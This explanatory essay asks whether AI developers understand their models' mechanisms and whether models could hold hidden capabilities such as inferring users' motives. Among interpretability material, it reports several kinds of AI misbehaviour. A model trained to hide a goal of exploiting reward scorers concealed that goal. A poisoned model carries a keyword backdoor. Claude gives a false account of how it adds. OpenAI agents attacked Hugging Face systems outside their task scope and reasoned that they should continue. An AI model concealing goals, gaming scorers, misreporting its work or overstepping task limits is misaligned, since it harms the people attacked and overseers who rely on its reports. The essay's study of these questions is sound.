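# Whether AI developers understand the inner workings of their models, and what that implies for hidden capabilities

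## What people write and what training produces

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by passing numbers through an artificial neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of stored values. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic write the software that sets those values, but nobody there picks them. Researchers disagree about how far anyone understands what the values do. If developers cannot explain how a model arrives at its outputs, the model might have abilities that they have never observed. For instance, it might use a method nobody has described to work out why a person is asking a question. Judging whether that is a serious possibility, and whether people could find out, starts with understanding how a model is made.

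Developers write a short program that specifies an *architecture*, meaning which numbers feed into which others and through what operations, and a *training objective*, which for a language model is at first to predict the next word of a text. They also choose the data. Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) puts the code for a network that can learn to recognise objects at under 100 lines. After training, the same network consists of millions of numbers, called *parameters* or weights. Large language models have billions or even trillions of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. Training sets the parameters, and they stay fixed when people use the model.

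Training starts from random parameters because researchers don't know how to choose good ones. The model receives a snippet of text and predicts the next word. A separate algorithm then nudges the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. Developers usually then add a stage called post-training, in which people or software score whole answers (by checking whether a piece of code runs, for example) and similar nudges favour answers that score well. Nobody writes a rule such as "if the user sounds upset, soften the reply" into the parameters, so if a model behaves that way, it is because of the nudges.

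Choosing the training data gives developers only limited control over the resulting network. Lillicrap and Kording point out that someone who had the contents of every training image and its label read aloud to them would still not grasp the whole. They argue that most of the information in a working network comes from this data, and so from the world, and very little from the code.

### One neuron by hand

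The basic unit of the arithmetic is the *neuron*, which combines several incoming numbers into one new number. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more parameter, the bias. In many networks a negative total then becomes zero. Take inputs of (1, 0, 1), weights of (2, −1, 0.5) and a bias of −1:

(1 × 2) + (0 × −1) + (1 × 0.5) − 1 = 1.5

The total is positive, so the neuron outputs 1.5. With inputs of (0, 1, 0), the total would be −2 and the output would be 0. The weights and the bias are the same in both cases. The output is an *activation*, a number the model computes anew for each input.

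A training step is almost as simple. Suppose the right output for (1, 0, 1) had been 1. The error is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, and calculus gives the direction in which to move each parameter to shrink that square. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become (1.9, −1, 0.4) and the bias −1.1, and the neuron now outputs 1.2. The middle weight stays the same because its input was zero, so it didn't contribute to the error. In a real network, only the final output has a right answer, so the algorithm works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, but the principle is the same.

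Anyone can check all of this by hand, but none of it reveals what the neuron detects. The numbers show only that the first and third inputs increase the neuron's output and the second decreases it. Those inputs might be the brightness of three pixels or the presence of three words. In any layer after the first, they are typically the outputs of other neurons, whose meaning is just as unclear.

### A written network and a trained one

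People sometimes call the parameters the model's code. Like code, the parameters determine what the machine does, but nobody wrote them to express an intention. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, also contained many numbers, but Yudkowsky and Soares, two prominent critics of the race towards more capable AI, write in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* that its engineers could have explained exactly what each one meant. The engineers would not have put in a part without knowing what it did.

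In November 2026 an experiment made it possible to compare written weights with trained ones. Researchers at MIT had reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could write out the weights of a small game-playing network in a single reply, with no training and no tools. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the work at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra's network for Breakout, a game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks, has 20,486 weights, only 815 of them nonzero. Only six of the 32 neurons in its first layer do anything. Two track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Two models translated the weights back into Python without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network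 in all 49,189 game states that the team tested.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, sets nearly all of a network's weights, and their median size is 0.08, compared with 10 or more in the written networks. Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on games of their own and showed Astra the weights. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time, but it wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it rather than whacking it with a separate action. The layout is visible in the weights because training doesn't change the weights on an input that is never active, as with the middle weight in the worked example. The first layer therefore keeps a rough record of where things appeared on the board.

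Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found much the same split with another model and another kind of network. He gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters each. Claude's local arithmetic was good, and it worked out, for instance, that one network had stopped after about three training steps. But its account of what the networks were for relied on well-known image datasets. It mistook a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognised animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a classifier of vehicles and animals, Claude still found the two groups but named the classes as if they were in the usual order, and got every name wrong.

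Both studies are small. Goworek and colleagues worked for three days, using code written mostly by the models under study, and most of Ahmed's results come from single runs. Both studies also tested a reader that had only the numbers, whereas researchers can run a network and intervene in it. Still, the difficulty seems to begin with small networks. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. A language model with 3.5 billion parameters is about a million times larger than the second group.

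Written networks are much easier to read than trained ones, but developers train networks because for most tasks nobody can spell out the program. Asked to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, Astra reached about 50% accuracy. A crude method that compares each image with the average image of each digit reached 82%, and training reached 97%. Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the general point with games. Three rules are enough never to lose at noughts and crosses, but centuries of instruction books have not reduced Go to a usable list of rules, and a network that plays Go well reflects that complexity. They doubted that brains can be summarised the way temperature and pressure summarise a gas, since the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and brain cells may each be unique. However, they allowed that someone might eventually find a compact description of trained networks. The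 search for one belongs to *interpretability*, the study of what a model's activations and parameters represent and compute.

### What it means to understand a model

The question whether developers understand their models has no single answer, because "understand" covers at least three things.

Understanding a model can mean three things. The first is understanding the *training procedure*: the architecture, the objective, the data, and how training adjusts the weights. Developers understand this well, which lets them build the next model. The second is understanding the model's *behaviour*, or what it tends to do with which inputs. Testing shows this for the inputs that somebody thought to test. The third is understanding the *mechanism*, the steps by which the model turns an input into an output, in terms that a person can follow and use to predict new cases. *Hyper-Representations* (2024)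 similarly distinguishes three ways to gain insight into a network, through its behaviour, the factors that generated the network, and its weights.

People can understand a neural network in one way without understanding it in others. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that the situation is like gardening, where you can plant the seed, water it and weed around it, and still have no idea how the tomato plant works. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of a bank whose neural network turns down Lucie for a loan. The bank offers her an accurate diagram of the network, with ten levels of 128 neurons each, but she can learn nothing from it about why she was refused.

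Developers can therefore have every number in a model without understanding how it works. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a car's differential, the set of gears that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Quantum physics governs every atom in the differential, but someone who asks how it works wants to hear about the gears. In a language model, the arithmetic of weights and activations corresponds to the atoms. Developers have all of that arithmetic but only partly understand the mechanisms it carries out, and how much they understand is disputed.

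### What "undisclosed" can mean

A *hidden capability* is something a model can do that its developers have not observed or heard of. A model uses an *undisclosed method* when its output does not reveal how it reached its answer. Neither term implies that the model is deliberately hiding anything. It helps to distinguish three situations that look alike from outside.

Sometimes an ability goes unnoticed because nobody has asked the model to use it. The ability to write weights may be an example. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, and two months later the MIT group was the first to report what the model could do with a list of weights. Goworek and colleagues take this as a hint that the ability arose as a side effect of other training. It is only a hint, since a company can know of an ability and not publish it. But nothing in the episode suggests that Astra was hiding anything, since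 it wrote weights when someone asked for them.

In other cases the model cannot accurately describe how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model incorrectly says it used the school method of carrying the 1. This false account need not be deceptive. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but learned to do sums separately, without such a guide.

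Anthropic also studied a version of Claude that researchers had deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the automated scorers used in training. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked directly, though the researchers found traces of it in the activations. The case shows that a model can conceal such a goal, but because the researchers planted it, the case doesn't show how often models come to do this without such training.

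The remedy differs in each situation. If nobody has asked, a wider range of tests may be enough. If the model cannot report how it works, more questions will only produce more textbook answers, and researchers have to examine its internals. If the model is concealing something, its answers can't be trusted, and perhaps a poor test score can't be either.

### Inferring what people want

Claims about what models can tell about people also conflate several kinds of inference. Suppose someone types, "How do I see what apps someone put on this phone last week?" A model might infer an *attribute* of the writer, such as age or native language, from the spelling and phrasing. It might also infer a *belief* (that another person has been using the phone), the *immediate intent* (to get a list of recent installations), and the *underlying motive* for wanting the list. The writer could be a parent worried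 about a child, a jealous partner, or someone who fears that a stalker has installed tracking software.

The question fits all three motives equally well, so a model would need evidence from elsewhere to tell them apart, perhaps from earlier in the conversation. *Motive inference* means working out what a person is trying to achieve, and why, from evidence that does not state it. Success at guessing someone's age is not evidence that a model can infer motives. Motive inferences are also the hardest of these to check. A tester can compare a guessed age with a birth certificate, but the jealous partner may lie about the motive, and many people are unsure of their own.

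### The argument to test

The worry about hidden abilities can now take the form of an argument in four steps.

1. Developers lack a full account of the mechanisms inside their models.
2. A model may therefore have abilities, or methods of reaching answers, that its developers do not know of.
3. Inferring people's motives may be one of them.
4. Humans could not verify whether it is.

Developers accept some form of the opening claim. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that the company designs the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge from them, and Anthropic writes that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

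A missing account of mechanism makes unknown abilities possible, but not likely. Before Anthropic traced how Claude does addition, nobody could have described the two paths involved, yet everyone knew that Claude could add. If developers can't explain how a model does something, they don't know its method, almost by definition. The addition case is an ordinary example of an undisclosed method. Showing that unknown abilities are likely requires further evidence, such as a record of abilities that surprised developers. The writing of weights might count towards such a record, if only weakly.

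The claim that models learn to infer people's motives also needs its own evidence. There is some reason to take it seriously, since what people write next often depends on what they want, and a system trained to predict their words might do better by tracking their aims. But that doesn't show that models can do this. A model could also infer motives openly, as a shop assistant does, so the ability would not have to be hidden.

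The claim that humans could not verify any of this is the strongest of the four, and it does not follow from the others. A behavioural test can reveal an ability without any knowledge of the mechanism, and one clear success is enough to show that the ability exists. Showing that an ability is absent takes far more evidence. Results can also be partial. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had poisoned during training so that a certain keyword made it write gibberish. Astra picked out the poisoned model in all ten runs, but it never found the keyword or worked out what the poisoning did. When a test is about motives, even a correct answer can be hard to recognise, because the tester has to know what the person really wanted.

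## What developers and their critics say about how much is understood

Developers' own statements are the most direct evidence for the first step of that argument, that nobody fully understands the mechanisms inside these models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a 2025 column, called this an "indisputable truth" and reported that none of the AI companies dispute it, though they maintain that people needn't fully understand a technology to tame or trust it. Developers differ a good deal in what they say is not understood and in what they think follows from that.

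The best-known admission comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and called this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He went on to say that when a model summarises a financial document, developers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words over others, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. In a footnote he compared models with economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain, which people understand in principle but not in detail. His admission is therefore about the mechanisms inside models, and he did not suggest that Anthropic is unsure how it trains them.

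Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million *features*, patterns of activations that stand for something a person can name, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Those figures would mean Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the model's features, but the billion is a guess, and naming a feature doesn't explain what the model does with it. He also wrote that opacity stops developers from predicting harmful behaviour or ruling it out, and makes definitive evidence of such dangers hard to find.

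Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar admission by video at a summit in Geneva on 30 May 2024. "We certainly have not solved interpretability," he told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic. The quotation is from a machine-made transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), but Axios later quoted the same sentence. Thompson asked whether this was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. Altman replied that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron either, yet people know that Thompson can follow rules and can ask him to explain his thinking. He said the behaviour of AI systems was "extremely well characterized".

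Altman was offering knowledge of how models behave as a substitute for knowledge of how they work. The comparison with Thompson's brain is weaker than it sounds, because a model's explanation of itself can be false, as when Claude claimed to have carried the 1. Later in the interview, Altman said it is a mistake to assume AI systems are human-like in their thinking, capabilities or limitations. If he is right, the ways people judge one another may not work on models. Amodei thought behaviour was a poor guide to deceit in particular, and compared relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists.

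By September 2026, developers had made more statements about what they understood. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) collected several in the week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Altman had written that no one fully understands the *consequences* of AI becoming so capable, which is a separate question from how a model works. Google DeepMind described its interpretability tools as a microscope for finding discrepancies between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that auditing models for bad aims was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. His remark is the most relevant to hidden capabilities, since his job involves looking for things that ordinary tests miss.

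### Horvitz and West's editorial

In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued that people's understanding of AI is slipping while AI's understanding of people is deepening. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports that they want people to keep enough insight for meaningful oversight, not to account for every parameter, and that they consider even partial understanding useful if it catches risks early.

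They gave three reasons for concern. First, AI systems increasingly design and refine other AI systems, so they can improve while people lose track of why. That would also erode developers' understanding of the training procedure, the part they know best. Second, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, increasingly communicate with one another, and their exchanges could drift away from human language and reasoning. Third, agents that stay active for long periods in someone's daily life can build a detailed picture of that person.

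According to TechRadar, Horvitz and West think that such systems may capture "latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty, and the need for social belonging". These motives are among the hardest to check. In the process they describe, an agent learns about a person from repeated contact, much as a long-serving secretary would, and nothing about that is secret. An editorial can make this possibility plausible, but only tests can show whether models capture these motives, and how accurately.

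Press reports differ on whether human understanding of AI is declining. TechRadar describes it as moving in the opposite direction from AI's understanding of people, which means it is declining. Liu Xia (2026), in *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*, a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, describes AI's understanding of people as overtaking people's understanding of AI, which could happen while both improve.

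An outright decline in understanding looks doubtful. Amodei pointed out in 2025 that researchers could now trace a network's "thoughts" and identify millions of concepts inside it, neither of which was possible a year earlier. But if models change faster than researchers can study them, researchers might still understand a smaller share of how they work. Horvitz (2024) made a similar point in *A Moment in Time for AI*, two years before the editorial, writing that capabilities were emerging faster than people's understanding of the principles underneath. The overtaking claim is harder to assess, because nobody has a common scale for comparing how well models understand people with how well people understand models.

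An incident in July 2026 supports the editorial in part. During a test, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators could later read one agent's reasoning in more or less plain English, so the language had not drifted far. The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking too, and it concluded that they should continue. But there was so much text that, VandeHei and Allen report, the outside investigators had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents".

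Horvitz and West's remedies follow from their three reasons. They want systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations that people can examine, though these will help only if they are accurate. They also want researchers to encourage agents to communicate in ways people can follow, and tests to look more like real use, since a model might learn to give evaluators what they expect. According to Liu, they consider monitoring behaviour far from sufficient. People also need to notice how AI reshapes their goals and judgement, and to stay willing to question that influence.

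### White boxes and glass boxes

In their essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope call neural networks white boxes, rejecting the usual description of them as black boxes. They say developers have full read and write access to a network's internals, which nobody has to a human brain, and can analyse or change them with essentially no effort or expense.

Developers do have access to every number in a model, and training depends on it. But that access does not reveal what the numbers mean, as with the single neuron worked out by hand. Belrose has since explained that her argument relies on developers being able to optimise a model's internals directly, whereas people can only influence each other through rewards and punishments. She thinks even developers who could only write prompts would be better placed than people dealing with other people, because they can run many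 controlled experiments. Her argument is mainly about control, and it could hold even if nobody understood the mechanisms.

Critics of the essay mostly accept that developers have access to their models' weights. Nate Soares wrote in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on". He considered having the weights a reason for hope, but the slow pace of interpretability research made him less hopeful. Another reply compares the developer to someone who walks past a dumpster without knowing that it holds a suitcase full of money they could freely take. Similarly, a model's ability to infer motives could stay hidden because nobody knows which numbers to inspect, even though all of them are available.

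Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, gave a section to the terms "black box" and "white box" but classed it among his more nitpicky points. One of his main reasons for pessimism was that competition between developers and coordination failures would remain dangerous even if controlling AI turned out to be technically easy.

Thomas Fel, who studies models that interpret images, prefers a third term. In Harvard Gazette's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, he describes a model as a "glass box" because researchers can see all the weights, numbers and geometry, but "we just don't know what it means yet". This seems the most accurate of the three descriptions, since it separates seeing from understanding. The "yet" is a prediction, though, and Fel was about to join Goodfire, an interpretability company.

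### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, agrees that people grow neural networks rather than construct them, and that developers know that the networks work but not how. He disagrees with Amodei that this is unprecedented. For a long time people knew only that steam engines worked, and the effort to find out why gave rise to thermodynamics. Ball sees interpretability as a similar effort, with one large advantage in that researchers have perfect information about what goes on inside a network, while most natural sciences struggle to get their data.

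Early steam engines show that a technology can be useful, and can improve, well before anyone has a theory of it. Their builders didn't know the general laws of heat and work, but they knew what each part was for, as Deep Blue's engineers did. The developers of a language model lack a general theory too, and they also don't know what its working parts are. Ignorance of thermodynamics made early engines inefficient, but it gave their owners no reason to suspect that the engines had undiscovered capabilities.

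Ball does not promise that researchers will develop a theory of neural networks comparable to thermodynamics. In 2024 he wrote that the networks may never be perfectly explainable in a way that satisfies human rationality, and he quotes a similar doubt from Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who pioneered interpretability research. Ball has become somewhat more hopeful since the researcher Nick Cammarata claimed that individual neurons are easier to interpret than they had seemed, but he warns that Cammarata may be wrong.

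### Whether safety needs a full account

Some critics think the search for mechanisms is a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components joined by weak connections, and that scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule of air, and few psychologists try to explain a decision by adding up each neuron's contribution.

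Hendrycks and Hiscott's central argument is that an advanced model is too large to be captured by an explanation a person can hold in mind. The model's weights fill a file measured in terabytes, while such an explanation might take up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a text that short could capture what the model does, the model itself could presumably have been far smaller. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it loses the rare cases, where the risks often arise.

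Hendrycks and Hiscott also think interpretability research has had enough time to prove itself, and that more than a decade of work has produced "roughly nonexistent" returns. One of their examples is the saliency map, an image meant to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps hardly changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values, so they could not have been showing what the model had learned. Another example is Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding features. The newsletter edition of their article makes a much larger claim than the version on the AI Frontiers site, that DeepMind downgraded mechanistic interpretability as a whole. However, DeepMind released its largest open set of interpretability tools in December 2025.

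Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study *representations*, patterns of activity across many neurons, and to steer models by strengthening or suppressing them. They note that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the whole matters more than any single part. They conclude that safety can make progress without mechanistic understanding.

The argument from size is a convincing reason to doubt that a model can be explained completely, but a weaker reason to doubt that a single question about it can be answered. Anthropic traced how Claude adds two numbers without explaining the rest of Claude, and finding out whether a model tracks users' motives might likewise require understanding only a small part of it. The point about rare cases matters more for showing that no part of the model tracks motives, because a summary is likely to leave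 out an ability that appears only in unusual conversations.

The two sides' goals are closer than their titles suggest. Amodei wants something like a medical scan, a check with a high probability of catching a wide range of problems. In April 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would achieve this within five to ten years, and Anthropic set a target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a brain scan shows blood flow and cannot trace thoughts neuron by neuron, so the comparison supports their approach. The two sides disagree more about the field's track record. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a draft answering the sceptics, Potts (2025) describes the field's success stories as multiplying fast.

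### Who is speaking

Nearly all of these people have something to promote. Amodei used his essay to argue for controls on chip exports to China, and he announced that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. Altman gave his interview just after OpenAI began training a new model and two of its leading safety researchers left, so he had reason to reassure people. Hendrycks helped develop the representation methods he recommends. Potts wrote for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised.

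These interests give little reason to doubt the basic admission that nobody can fully explain these models at the level of mechanism. Amodei and Altman run rival companies, Soares fears what both are building, and Hendrycks thinks Amodei's favoured research will fail, yet all four accept it. The admission can also hurt developers commercially. Amodei notes that lenders must by law be able to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that business. His forecast of five to ten years and Altman's assurance about well-characterised behaviour deserve more suspicion, because each favours what the speaker was selling or defending at the time.

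Insiders are in a weaker position on hidden capabilities. They can reliably say that they cannot explain something, but they can't report an ability that nobody has noticed. At most, they can describe being surprised. The Korea Times' October editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) attributes the year's surprises, the recent "rogue" incidents, less to mysterious new capabilities than to flaws in oversight and engineering. It also cites the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, on the lack of consensus about human extinction, but that is a separate question from how well anyone understands the models. If the editorial is right about the incidents, they add little to the case for unknown abilities. They also could not have revealed an ability that caused no trouble, such as quietly working out why someone is asking a question.

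## What taking networks apart has shown

An ability that nobody has noticed in a model's behaviour might still be detectable inside the model. Interpretability researchers look for such abilities by reverse-engineering trained networks. Their most complete successes so far have been with networks far too small to be useful.

### A network that adds by turning a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small networks that add numbers the way people add hours on a 12-hour clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. The networks did the same with 113 in place of 12. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 112, they had to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They were transformers, the design behind today's large language models, but with only one layer.

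Nobody told the networks how to add. Nanda and colleagues found that training had produced a method from trigonometry, which turns addition into rotation:

1. The network places each number on a circle with 113 evenly spaced positions, so each step is *w* = 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. It represents a number *a* by the cosine and sine of its angle, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*).
2. It combines the two numbers with a school identity, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and a matching one for the sine. This has the same effect as turning a clock hand through both angles.
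3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when the hand points exactly at *c*.

To add 70 and 60 modulo 113, the network places 70 at 223.0 degrees on a circle and 60 at 191.2 degrees. The angles add up to 414.2 degrees, and subtracting one full turn leaves 54.2 degrees, the position of 17, which is the correct answer (130 − 113). On this circle 17 scores 1, but 18 is only one step away and scores 0.998. The network separates them more clearly by using several circles with steps of different sizes. If each step were 40 times as large, 18 would score −0.61. Only the right answer scores 1 on every circle, so it has the highest total when the network adds up the scores.

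Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights and activations, and deleted components to see whether performance changed as the account predicted. They said they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm, and nobody has done anything comparable for a commercial language model. The account may still be incomplete. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that the networks contain only two important kinds of *circuit*, a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. One kind stores memorised answers and the other does the trigonometry.

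The networks showed a pattern in training known as grokking. They first memorised the sums in their training data and failed on new ones, then much later began to get new sums right, seemingly all at once. Inside the networks, the change was gradual. The trigonometric circuit formed while the memorised answers still dominated, and the networks then shed those answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that the responsible components arose before the sharp improvement on new sums. So for a while the networks contained much of a general method for addition that a test would have missed. This is a small but well-documented case of a mechanism existing before it shows in behaviour. However, the researchers knew what to track during training only because they had already worked out the finished method.

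Correct answers also don't show which method a network uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. For instance, one-layer transformers used between three and eight circles, while a simpler kind of network used every distinct circle available, which is 56 when the modulus is 113. The paper argues that these solutions share a single algorithm at a more abstract level, so whether two networks use "the same method" depends partly on how detailed the description is. But two networks can give identical answers even when their parts do different things. The same could be true of two language models that are equally good at guessing why someone is asking a question.

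### Why larger networks looked tangled

The addition network was easier to study than a language model because the researchers knew exactly what task it performed, and the mathematics of that task was already familiar. With a larger network, the obvious way to begin is to take one neuron at a time, collect the inputs that activate it most, and see what they have in common.

Attempts to interpret neurons one at a time often failed. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google made in 2014, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it seems to have several unrelated meanings. Their leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*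 explains that with one concept per neuron, a network of 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, many of which would be details such as a dog's face. In the essay's example of superposition, two neurons represent five concepts. If neuron A is at 0.5 and neuron B is at 0, the concept is "dog", and if A is at 1 and B is at 0.5, it is "apple".

Superposition sometimes makes a network confuse one concept with another. Suppose the activations of two neurons are plotted on the two axes of a graph, and five concepts are arrows of equal length from the centre, 72 degrees apart. To test for a concept, the network measures how far the current activations point along that concept's arrow. When only concept 1 is present, its own arrow scores 1, the arrows on either side score 0.31 and the other two score −0.81, so the network can safely ignore any score below 0.5. But when concepts 1 and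 3 are present together, their arrows partly cancel and each scores only 0.19, while concept 2, which lies between them, scores 0.62. The network then misses both concepts that are present and detects one that is absent. Superposition therefore works well only for concepts that rarely occur together.

If language models store concepts this way, researchers need to find the arrows rather than read single neurons. These arrows are the *features* that Amodei was counting in Claude 3 Sonnet.

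### Sparse autoencoders

Anthropic found those features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second and simpler network that tries to untangle the activations of the first. The procedure goes like this:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one point in the network.
2. The autoencoder turns each recording into a much longer list of numbers, with one entry for each candidate feature.
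3. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the list, by scaling each feature's arrow by its entry and adding the results.
4. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but penalises entries other than zero, so that only a few features are active at a time.
5. People, or another language model, read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and suggest a name for it.

A feature's name is a guess about what the feature does. Researchers can test the guess by *steering*, which means deliberately changing activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, Anthropic boosted a feature in Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought the bridge into its answers even when it was irrelevant. Names are easier to misread when a feature looks dangerous. Anthropic's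 report on Claude 3 Sonnet, in its online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, warned that a model can have a feature for lies without lying, and called the research very preliminary.

A more basic problem is that sparse autoencoders can appear to work on networks that have learned nothing. When researchers applied them to transformers whose parameters were still random, the autoencoders produced features that looked about as interpretable as those from trained models, and common measures of quality were broadly similar. This may be because the text itself contains the structure and a random network largely preserves it. For example, a random network still gives the word "bridge" a consistent pattern of activations, which an autoencoder can pick out.

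The January 2026 revision of this work concludes that some features of trained models clearly come from computation the models have learned, and it does not dismiss sparse autoencoders. But the usual summary scores often can't show whether a particular autoencoder has captured these more complex features, so the researchers recommend checking results against a suitable random baseline. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is supported by a better kind of evidence, because changing it changed what Claude wrote. A feature that someone has merely named "the user is worried" might only track the word "worried".

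### Tracing one answer through Claude

Features show what is present at some point in a model, but not how it got there. In March 2025 Anthropic published a way to trace the connections between features, which produces a diagram called an *attribution graph*.

The researchers first train a set of features to substitute for the model's neurons. They run this substitute on a single prompt and note which features become active. For each active feature, they calculate how much every earlier feature raised or lowered it. The resulting diagram leads from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the model's next word. It has too many links to read, so the researchers remove the weak ones and group similar features together. Where the substitute fails to match the real model, the diagram contains an error term that nobody can interpret. Finally, the researchers change the important features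 in the real model to check whether the diagram is right.

In the best-known result, the researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Time reports that words rhyming with "grab it" were already active at the break between the two lines, and that Claude built the second line to end in "rabbit". The researchers had expected it to choose its words one by one and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green" and no longer rhymed.

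Those interventions are the strongest part of the evidence because they show that the early activity affected what came later. They also suggest that "predicts the next word" is a better description of how people train a model than of what the model does. Emmanuel Ameisen, an Anthropic interpretability researcher, said in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that these models commonly look ahead by several words. Like Claude's two-path addition, planning a rhyme is a method that isn't visible in the output, since the finished couplet would look the same without it. People found both methods, although no developer had put them there.

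The researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they are a poor guide to how well Claude can be understood in general. Even successful analyses took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words and captured only part of the computation. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so it can't reveal an ability that Claude would use only on a different prompt.

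### Cammarata's claim that the tangle was a mistake

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are both based on the assumption that neurons are too muddled to read directly. Cammarata, who helped establish that assumption, withdrew it on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and his colleagues misread the original evidence, that superposition was the wrong explanation for it, and that researchers can study most neurons as they are. He works at Goodfire and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

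Cammarata began with the cat-and-car neuron. He had seen the grid of images that activate it hundreds of times, but had never stopped to ask what they might all have in common. When he did, he saw that the neuron detects V shapes, such as the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. This reading also covers cases that nobody had in mind when they named the neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* lists V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes among the things that activate it, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds pool tables, and notes that the neuron does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron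 still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

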